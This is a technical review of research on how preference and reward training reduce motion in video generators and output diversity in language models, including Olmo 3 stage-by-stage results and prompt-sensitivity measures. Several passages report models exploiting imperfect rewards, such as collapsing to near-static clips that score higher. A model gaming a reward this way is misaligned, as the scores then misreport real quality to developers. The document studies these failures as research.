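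People do not seem to prefer stillness for its own sake. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three progressively stiller versions of videos produced by editing models. The first showed every second frame twice, the second showed every fourth frame four times, and the third repeated the opening frame throughout. They did not alter the frames, so the stiller versions had no fewer distorted limbs. In a study with 25 raters, people preferred the original to the first version in 96% of votes and to the second in 98%.

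Automatic scores usually favoured versions with less motion. Li and colleagues tested a composite reward that combined the match to the instruction, similarity to the source video and consistency between frames. It gave its highest score to a stiller version for 97% of edits. VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences, has a separate score for motion quality. That score favoured a stiller version 98% of the time and was highest, on average, for completely frozen clips. Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, rated frozen clips lowest but gave the version with the least motion removed 5.38 out of 7, slightly above the original's 5.29.

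### Dynamic Degree

Most studies of this problem use Dynamic Degree, a metric from the VBench benchmark that measures the percentage of clips that count as dynamic. A neural network estimates each clip's optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. As *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) explains, a clip counts as dynamic if the flow exceeds a threshold in a large enough share of its intervals. The flow threshold and the required share both depend on the video's resolution.

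The metric does not check whether the prompt asked for the motion. *MotiF* (2024) also found that flow-based metrics tend to favour movement of the camera or background over movement of objects. But leaving motion out of an evaluation is worse. In *MotiF*'s run of VBench's image-to-video test, completely static videos beat real models on most metrics except Dynamic Degree and camera motion.

An early experiment shows that the choice of reward directly affects motion. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OnlineVPO*, trained the video model OpenSora with DPO, using a reward model to rank new clips during training. They changed only which of the reward model's scores determined the ranking. Dynamic Degree, initially 44, fell to 38 when they rewarded visual quality, stayed at 44 when they rewarded text match and rose to 57 for motion. Rewarding motion also lowered the aesthetic score from 52.7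 to 49.0, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to motion blur. The training procedure also affected Dynamic Degree, which dropped to 28 when they ranked a fixed set of clips before training.

### One model and three combinations of rewards

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the largest loss of motion, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*. They trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video model. Like GRPO, their algorithm scores each clip relative to its group, which here has eight clips. It then mixes the clip with fresh noise and trains the network to point towards the clip if its reward was above average, and away from it otherwise. Adding fresh noise to the clip means the algorithm does not need to store the original denoising steps. By default, they used no penalty for moving away from the original model.

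Their first reward was VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human judgements, with scores for text match, motion quality and visual quality. For the second, they replaced the visual-quality score with HPSv3, an image reward model also trained on human preferences. The third added an automatic reward for motion. The trained models generated their clips without classifier-free guidance.

| Training reward | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall score |
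|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| None, with guidance | 65.28 | 83.10 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus motion | 75.00 | 84.13 |

These Dynamic Degree scores are all multiples of 1/72, so they probably come from 72 clips. If so, 39 clips moved before training and only 2 after training on VideoAlign. After training on HPSv3, the overall score was more than 4 points higher than that of the unguided original model, although almost every clip was static. Dynamic Degree is one of 16 dimensions in that score, so gains in the others can outweigh a large drop in motion.

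The motion-quality score from VideoReward, the VideoAlign project's reward model, did not prevent the collapse. The test by Li and colleagues suggests this was because the score increased as clips became stiller.

The added reward measures optical flow in eight pairs of neighbouring frames. It averages the flow over the fastest 5% of pixels and gives full credit above a threshold, which is about 11 pixels per frame at the resolution used. Dynamic Degree measures something close to this, so its rise to 75 mainly shows that training increased the rewarded quantity. VBench's human-action score is more independent evidence because it measures whether a clip shows the action in the prompt. It rose from 79 for the unguided original to 95, almost the same as the guided original's 96.

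The motion reward does not depend on the prompt, but it could still restore a response to motion words that was lost through saturation. Suppose a model produces movement in 90% of clips for action prompts and 10% for quiet scenes. If training divides the odds of movement by 40, about as much as in the VideoAlign run, the shares fall to 18% and 0.3%, and users will rarely see movement for either kind of prompt. A reward that multiplied the odds by 40 would restore the original shares. Choi and colleagues compared the three combinations only on Dynamic Degree and the overall score, so it is unclear whether the nearly static models still responded weakly to motion words.

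### Pairs that share one motion

Wu and colleagues changed the comparisons instead of adding a reward. They made two noisy copies of a real video, each 65% to 80% noise but with different noise samples, and had the model denoise both. The early denoising steps largely determine a clip's motion. The model starts after those steps, from a mixture that already contains the real video's motion, so the two clips move in nearly the same way and differ in details such as the shape of a hand. Neither clip can be preferred for being much stiller, so the comparison gives DPO little signal to reduce motion.

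Training on these pairs preserved motion but improved visual quality and text match less than training on ordinary pairs did. Wu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare each one-second segment separately, which is possible because the clips are aligned in time. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single label for the whole pair would have rewarded the winner's bad segments along with its good ones. DenseDPO combines the shared motion with these segment labels. It used 10,000 labelled pairs, while ordinary DPO used 30,000.

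The table shows results on two sets of prompts for videos with demanding motion. The text-match score comes from VisionReward, a model that rates videos by answering a checklist of questions.

| Training | Dynamic Degree, VideoJAM-bench | Text match, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic Degree, MotionBench | Text match, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 0.77 | 83.7 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 0.87 | 72.6 | 0.36 |
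| Shared motion, one label per pair | 84.7 | 0.84 | 80.0 | 0.35 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 0.86 | 84.7 | 0.36 |

Ordinary DPO improved text match on both sets while reducing motion, even though the prompts asked for movement. DenseDPO achieved about the same text match without reducing motion. This is good evidence that differences in motion within the training pairs caused much of the decline.

The shared motion in DenseDPO's pairs also limits what the model can learn. If both clips show a man running, choosing between them cannot teach the model to show running when the prompt asks for it. DenseDPO therefore probably does more to preserve the model's existing response to motion words than to strengthen it.

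### Motion loss without preferences

Supervised fine-tuning without a reward can also make clips stiller. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a starting image, on about 4,000 real clips, and its dynamic-degree score fell from 0.67 to 0.33. They point out that the ordinary denoising objective does not explicitly encourage the model to preserve the amount of motion. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, supervised fine-tuning changed Dynamic Degree by less than 1.5 points on either set of prompts. To attribute a loss of motion to the reward, researchers therefore need a comparison in which only the reward or the preference pairs change.

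Ye and colleagues trained networks to distinguish real clips from generated ones by their motion, and used the networks' scores as rewards. A reward based only on motion between neighbouring frames raised the average of VBench's motion metrics from 85.9 to 91.0. But it also lowered the appearance average from 83.7 to 81.6 and increased the measured distance from real videos by about a quarter, which suggests the model was exploiting the reward. The full method also rewards realistic paths of points across the whole clip and keeps updating the networks during training. It raised the motion average less, to 87.0, but barely lowered the appearance average.

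### A better text score with less motion

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising for a reward that favours stillness. In one experiment, they kept the editing model's weights fixed and adjusted the starting noise of individual clips to increase the composite reward. Motion fell by 55%, while CLIP-T, which measures how well the video matches the text, rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the editing model UniVideo on the composite reward, using a version of DRaFT. Motion fell by 28% across all test clips and by 61% among clips that originally had genuine motion, where CLIP-T rose by 0.05. This second group was probably very small. They report a p-value of 0.016 for a comparison in which every clip changed in the same direction, which corresponds to six clips. The effect on motion also depended on the model, since the same reward increased motion by 19%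 across eight clips on CogVideoX-2b.

CLIP-T can rise as motion falls because it compares the text with the appearance of the frames. The score changed little even when Li and colleagues froze a clip. If a user asks for a woman in a red coat who starts to run, a sharp, motionless picture of her in mid-stride may match the text better, frame by frame, than a blurred clip in which she runs. Training could then strengthen the model's response to "red" and weaken its response to "run" while CLIP-T still improved. VideoReward's text-match score, by contrast, fell steadily as Li and colleagues removed motion.

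Li and colleagues did not compare different motion instructions, so their experiment shows how a text score can miss such a failure but does not measure the failure. It does suggest that the model responded less to the source video, which an editing model receives along with the instruction. Unless the instruction changes the action, the edited clip should keep the source's motion. Motion fell most in clips that had moved at the start, so moving and still clips probably became more alike.

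Their remedy is to give the reward model the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. They trained it to prefer original edits to versions with less motion or with random jitter. Fine-tuning with this reward changed motion by only +1% on UniVideo and +9% on CogVideoX-2b. The jittered examples were needed because a reward model trained without them preferred the original to a jittered version only 53% of the time.

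### Variety and the response to motion words

These studies' main results cover different combinations of the three effects. The table also includes *Diffusion-DRF*, the only study here that measures variety between clips.

| Study | Amount of motion | Variety between clips for one prompt | Response to motion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Dynamic Degree | no | action and camera scores |
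| Wu and colleagues | Dynamic Degree | no | only as part of general text match |
| Li and colleagues | optical flow | no | no |
| Ye and colleagues | Dynamic Degree and a motion score | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dynamic Degree | no | no |
| *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) | no | diversity score | scores for camera motion and changing attributes |

*Diffusion-DRF* compares several rewards on the same small Wan2.1 model. In its own method, a vision-language model answers questions about each clip's physics, visual quality and match to the prompt, and the video model learns to get better answers. The tests come from *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to VBench. Its camera score measures whether the camera moves as the prompt asks, and its attribute score measures whether something changes as described, such as a leaf turning from green to red.

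| Training reward | Diversity | Camera motion | Changing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| PickScore | 29.5 | 22.8 | 39.2 |
| VideoAlign | 52.4 | 23.2 | 41.8 |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | 64.4 | 24.7 | 42.9 |

Training on PickScore halved diversity but slightly raised both scores for following motion instructions, so a video model can lose much of its variety without responding less to these instructions. The method in *Diffusion-DRF* raised all three scores, so variety does not have to fall for a model to follow motion instructions better. The gains in camera motion are weak evidence that the rewards increased sensitivity, because they are only 2 to 4 points and each row shows the best checkpoint on this benchmark.

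The most direct test would change a single action word, such as "walks" to "runs", while keeping the starting noise fixed, and would be run both before and after training. None of the six studies reports this test. The closest is the camera test in VBench's image-to-video set, which pairs the same image with different camera instructions, such as panning left or zooming in. Choi and colleagues ran it on SkyReels, a model that animates a starting image. They trained the model with velocity matching and with DiffusionNFT, using the same combination of rewards for both.

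| Version of SkyReels | Dynamic Degree | Camera motion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 64.6 | 31.3 |
| Original, with guidance | 48.0 | 33.7 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.6 | 30.9 |
| Velocity matching | 72.4 | 30.9 |

The two trained models differ by 25 points in Dynamic Degree but have the same camera score. Guidance slightly improved the response to camera instructions while reducing motion, which it had increased on Wan2.1. The amount of motion is therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows camera instructions. The motion reward for SkyReels may also have contributed to the unchanged camera score. It subtracts the median flow in each frame, so a pan, which moves most pixels by a similar amount, earns little reward.

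## Language models: where variety is lost in Olmo 3

Researchers at first mostly blamed RLHF for the similarity of chat models' answers. Later studies compared models from each stage of training and often found that variety falls most at an earlier stage, when the model learns to imitate example responses. Almost all of these studies compare several answers to the same prompt, so they measure output entropy, or a stand-in for it, and are poor evidence about input sensitivity. The exception is across-input diversity, a measure that compares answers to different prompts.

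### The early case against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the language model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity is the diversity among the summaries of a single post, averaged over all the posts. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a set containing one summary of each post.

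They measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct word sequences, and the second uses Sentence-BERT, a network that represents the meaning of a text as a vector. On both measures, RLHF greatly reduced diversity per input but only slightly reduced it across inputs. The third measure, based on how often texts contradict each other, hardly changed.

Kirk and colleagues took the small fall in across-input diversity as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. For the Sentence-BERT measure, a little algebra suggests otherwise. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so on average

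across-input distance = per-input distance + ½ × squared distance between the average vectors of two posts

The last term measures how far the summaries move when the post changes. Suppose the per-input distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the across-input distance falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The last term must then rise from 0.40 to 0.55. Kirk and colleagues also found a large fall in per-input distance and a small fall in across-input distance, so the last term must have risen for their summaries too. RLHF therefore seems to have made the summaries less varied for each post and more dependent on the post. This result is about replacing one whole post with another, which is a much larger change than editing a few words.

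The study's evidence against RLHF had other limits. It compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so it did not measure how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, reduced per-input diversity further.

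In the same period, forum users disagreed about which stage was responsible. An earlier post had reported that OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer, and linked this to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared it with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for a random integer up to 100, the supervised model strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not. Across several prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

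One reader objected that next-word entropy can miss the sameness people notice. A model may have many possible wordings at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The reader had also found the RLHF model's poems far more alike than the supervised model's. The dispute rested on a handful of prompts and personal impressions, but a later result about wording and meaning is consistent with the objection. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes the variety of next-word predictions from that of whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

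### Three training lines from one base model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. This allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to follow variety from one stage to the next. They studied 13 models with 7 billion parameters, which are the base model and three lines of training that lead from it:

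- The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
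- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that the developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure is the average Sentence-BERT distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

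| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO in both lines. The Instruct line started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and fine-tuning on a broader set of examples restored 24 points, leaving a net loss of 38%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase or reduce variety, depending on the examples.

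Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models with people in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. On survey questions, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, they measured how similar the programs were instead of counting exact matches. Some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

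Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the collision probabilities of the target and the model cannot differ by more than the square root of KL(target ‖ model). For example, if the divergence is 0.01 nats, they differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its examples accurately must therefore be roughly as varied as the examples are. Those examples may not vary much if they come from two similar teachers, as in the Think line.

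DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the Think model having little variety left before DPO. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a larger share of the Instruct line's remaining variety, about 37% compared with 11% in the Think line. The two lines used different preference pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

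The average also hides large differences between tasks. These are the Sentence-BERT distances for four tasks in the Instruct line:

| Task | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
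| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

For news summaries, DPO removed more variety than supervised fine-tuning. For stories and contested topics, most of the loss came before DPO. For school mathematics, DPO increased variety, and reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. So no single stage accounts for the loss in every task, even within one model line.

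The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training changed them little, so their result does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety. On GSM8K, they answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The type of reward also mattered. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one rewarded for passing programming tests kept 88%.

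Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think line's answers alike. They made the models skip the reasoning and concluded that variety did not return. Their figures support this for mathematics and contested topics but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, but quality also fell sharply, so some of the added variety may come from bad summaries.

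All these results come from models of one size. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the percentages might differ at the settings people use.

### Different words with the same meaning

After post-training, the Olmo models' answers became much closer in meaning but not in wording. The average Sentence-BERT distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A count of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, stayed level or rose. For stories by the Think model, this count rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

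Measures of word variety and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions because a model can express one idea in many ways. "The storm kept the children indoors" and "Heavy rain trapped the kids at home" share almost no words, but their Sentence-BERT vectors would be close together. A model that told this story 16 times in different words would show high word variety but little variety of meaning.

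Part of the rise in the Olmo models' scores may also come from less repetition within answers rather than a wider choice of words. The word count pools all 16 answers, so a model that repeats the same sentences within one answer adds length without adding new sequences, which lowers its score. Conjecture found that the base language model fell into such loops more often than the fine-tuned ones.

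The answers can also disagree while their topics and style converge. Karouzos and colleagues used another network to judge whether each pair of answers agreed or contradicted each other. On contested topics, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but the Instruct model's did not. The measure cannot distinguish a range of opinions from inconsistency.

### How much of the loss is wrong answers

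Better accuracy alone can reduce variety, as with the image model trained by Flow-GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recalculated diversity using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program can check the answers.

When only correct answers were compared, 83% of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as length limits. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and less than 10% on the HumanEval programming problems. Sentence-BERT measures variety in programs poorly, though, and by measures designed for code, the Think model's correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's.

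Removing mistakes usually makes answers depend more on the problem, as with the image model's sharpened skills. This almost certainly happened on GSM8K, where the share of correct answers rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in Think. But if a model always uses the same one of several valid solutions, its answers become less varied without depending any more on the problem. The split by correctness roughly shows which kind of loss is larger, although Karouzos and colleagues did not use it to measure sensitivity.

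Repeated sampling is less useful when a model's answers vary less. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24% but the Think model's by 0.4%, because the Think model was already right most of the time and its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, choosing the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer tended to be the misconception.

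### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured entropy step by step instead of comparing finished answers. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output in nats and N is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). B is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. Small differences add up quickly. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 corresponds to about 40 million equally likely texts, and a factor of 1.2 to only 38.

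Base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families had branching factors two to five times as high as the versions tuned to follow instructions and preferences. The gap was often widest at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the tuned version. This helps explain why changing the sampling temperature has little effect on the tuned versions, which have few other likely tokens to choose from.

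The Llama comparison combines all the training stages after the base model. Yang and colleagues measured the stages separately in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on a story-writing task. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42% and DPO lowered it by 21%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In a separate set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and RLHF with PPO each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17.

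The branching factor also falls as an answer gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Some of the narrowing in long answers therefore comes from the model's dependence on its own earlier text rather than from preference training.

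Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model already contains narrow paths through the space of possible texts, and that training steers the model onto them rather than creating them. To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each answer, while a much smaller instruction-trained model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next word had a low probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. The result fits the hypothesis, but the smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, so the design itself removes some of the entropy.

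One of their experiments did change the input. They gave models a task and a partly completed plan, followed by a message that either reported normal progress or described an event that made part of the plan impossible. The unexpected message raised the branching factor, but by less in the more heavily trained models. Because the branching factor measures a model's uncertainty and not which actions it chooses, a model that moved confidently from one plan to another would show no change, however sensitive it was to the message.

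### A shared opening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reported an especially clear loss of variety at the start of answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematical problems. The rewards came from checked answers, so this is evidence about verifiable rewards, not preferences. They generated 16 responses from each model to each of 120 AIME competition problems. The base model's 16 responses had 15.6 distinct openings on average, and the trained model's had 3.2. Most of the trained model's responses began "Alright, I have this problem".

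When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The trained model reached 19.3%, so this one word recovered about 35% of the gain. This supports the idea that a base model is already capable of useful lines of reasoning that a few words can elicit.

Later choices mattered more. Zhang and colleagues ran both models together, using the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. The base model wrote everything else. This combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy and kept much more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Much of the variety lost in training therefore did not have to be lost to improve accuracy.

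The same training seems to have made the start of the response less sensitive to the problem and the final answer more sensitive. The base model often started with the calculation, which differs from problem to problem, while the trained model's standard opening hardly varies with the problem. But the trained model's final answers were correct nearly twice as often, so they must depend more on the problem.

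Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, offers a reason why a habit could spread to all prompts. The last layer of a language model gives every possible token a score, which it computes from a vector φ that represents the text so far. Suppose training rewards the token "Alright" after context c. The direct effect of the change to the last layer on the score of "Alright" in another context c′ is proportional to

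φ(c) · φ(c′)

In the two models Tomihari examined, the vectors for different contexts had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. A reward for "Alright" after one problem would therefore also make that word more likely after many others. Changes to the model's earlier layers can separate contexts, so this part of the update does not determine the outcome alone, but it tends to change the model's output in nearly the same way whatever the prompt.

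*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a related effect. During reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, models gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, even to questions they had never solved. They had earned no reward for correct answers to those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions they could solve.

### When preference training adds variety

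DPO does not always reduce entropy. Besides the increase in the Instruct line on GSM8K, it slightly raised the Think line's diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) applied DPO and IPO, a close relative of DPO, to instruction-trained models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Throughout training, they measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens as a stand-in for per-input diversity. This entropy rose early in training and later fell.

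The rise is possible because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. Both can become less likely as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other outputs. The table shows an invented example with three possible outputs.

| Point in training | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Ratio of chosen to rejected | Entropy |
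|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 1.16 bits |
| Early | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10 | 1.23 bits |
| Late | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 100 | 0.48 bits |

The ratio improves throughout, but by the end the model usually produces an output that nobody preferred. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their models, which often began to win fewer comparisons with a competitor at the same point that entropy began to fall. They therefore suggest monitoring entropy to decide when to stop training.

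Shi and colleagues also measured across-input diversity by counting distinct word sequences across answers to different prompts. It kept rising even after the entropy had begun to fall. They think the models had started to include irrelevant or nonsensical words, which would also increase the count, so the rise need not mean that the answers followed their prompts more closely. Unlike the Sentence-BERT distances in the summary experiment, this count can't be split neatly into variety within prompts and differences between them.

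Developers can also choose preference pairs that reward variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method that generates a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would often pair the best answer with the worst, whereas DivPO pairs the rarest good answer with the most common poor one. The loss function is the same as in DPO. DivPO favours good answers that are currently unlikely, which makes it possible for a tilted distribution to gain entropy.

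Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. With pairs drawn from the model's latest outputs, DivPO raised the diversity of these attributes by up to 30% over the original model. Compared with DPO, diversity was up to 46% higher and quality was better. In a separate task, generating keywords for a story, diversity rose by up to 75%.

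In the invented-person task, DPO reduced variety more when it trained on the model's latest outputs. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in their story-writing test, where iterative DPO, which collects new preferences as the model changes, kept more variety than ordinary DPO. The difference may come from the tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all the invented people, so a model that had begun to produce a few names more often would keep adding them to its own training data. With only one prompt, the experiment also cannot measure input sensitivity.

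## Language models: the same question in other words

People can ask a language model for the capital of Australia in different words, misspell "capital" or lay the question out as a form. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on these irrelevant changes, so in the tilted distribution the log-odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" are as sensitive to them as in the reference model. Real training often changes this sensitivity, and whether it rises or falls depends on the type of training, the model and sometimes the measure.

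### POSIX

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index of sensitivity to wording that needs no correct answers. For one request, take N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. The sensitivity for that request is

ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log[p(yⱼ|xᵢ)/p(yⱼ|xⱼ)]|

where Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ in tokens. Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over many requests. At a value of 0.25, a change of wording typically alters the probability per token by a factor of about 1.28, and at 0.66 by a factor of about 1.93.

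If the responses are sampled at random, the average log-ratio, without the absolute value, is the KL divergence between the output distributions for two wordings. POSIX is therefore closely related to I(X;Y|M), the part of mutual information that comes from wording alone.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned or chat versions, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and open-ended instructions from the Alpaca collection. Each cell gives POSIX for the base model, then for the tuned one.

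| Model | Layout, multiple choice | Paraphrase, multiple choice | Layout, open-ended | Paraphrase, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12, 0.81 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11, 1.05 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22, 1.46 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67, 1.50 | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.28, 0.63 |

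On open-ended instructions, all four tuned models were more sensitive to paraphrases than their base models, but none was more sensitive to layout. Spelling mistakes also affected the tuned models more on these instructions. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity. The tuned models had received different combinations of supervised and preference training, so the table cannot show which stage caused the changes.

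A fall in output entropy can raise POSIX even if users notice no difference. Suppose a model can answer with "yes" or "yeah", each a single token. The base model says "yes" 60% of the time for one wording of the question and 40% for another, which gives a POSIX of 0.41. If training changes these figures to 95% and 5%, POSIX rises to 2.94, although both words still give the user the same answer. Some of the increase for open-ended instructions may arise this way, because tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one phrasing.

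### What accuracy hides and exaggerates

Many researchers instead measure the spread, which is the score with the best wording minus the score with the worst. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a spread of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats, and one of 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat.

The spread can also miss sensitivity. A model that gives ten different wrong answers to ten wordings of a question scores zero each time, just like a model that gives the same wrong answer to all ten. Averaging over questions can hide changes that offset each other. Sadrieh found that a single template (fixed text into which each question is inserted) was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability for individual questions came from the particular combination of template and question.

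A rise in overall ability can have the opposite effect and make a model look more sensitive. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, scored answers by how much their text overlapped with the expected answer. The base model Llama3.2-1B scored 0.089 with the best templates and 0.030 with the worst, a spread of 0.059, which was small because the model failed with all of them. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.629 and 0.210, and the spread was about seven times as large. In both cases, though, the worst score was about a third of the best, so fine-tuning made this model more sensitive if sensitivity is measured by the difference between the two scores, but not if it is measured by their ratio.

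The spread also depends on how answers are obtained. When Sadrieh and Štefánik took the listed answer to which the same fine-tuned model assigned the highest probability, the spread was 0.14 instead of 0.42. Much of the larger spread probably reflects whether the model wrote its answer in the expected form.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's sensitivity to wording before any preferences or rewards are introduced. Developers usually compute the fine-tuning loss only on the tokens of the example responses. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) weighted prompt and response tokens separately in this loss. They fine-tuned five base models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, making 525 models, and measured POSIX on variants of 5,000 instructions.

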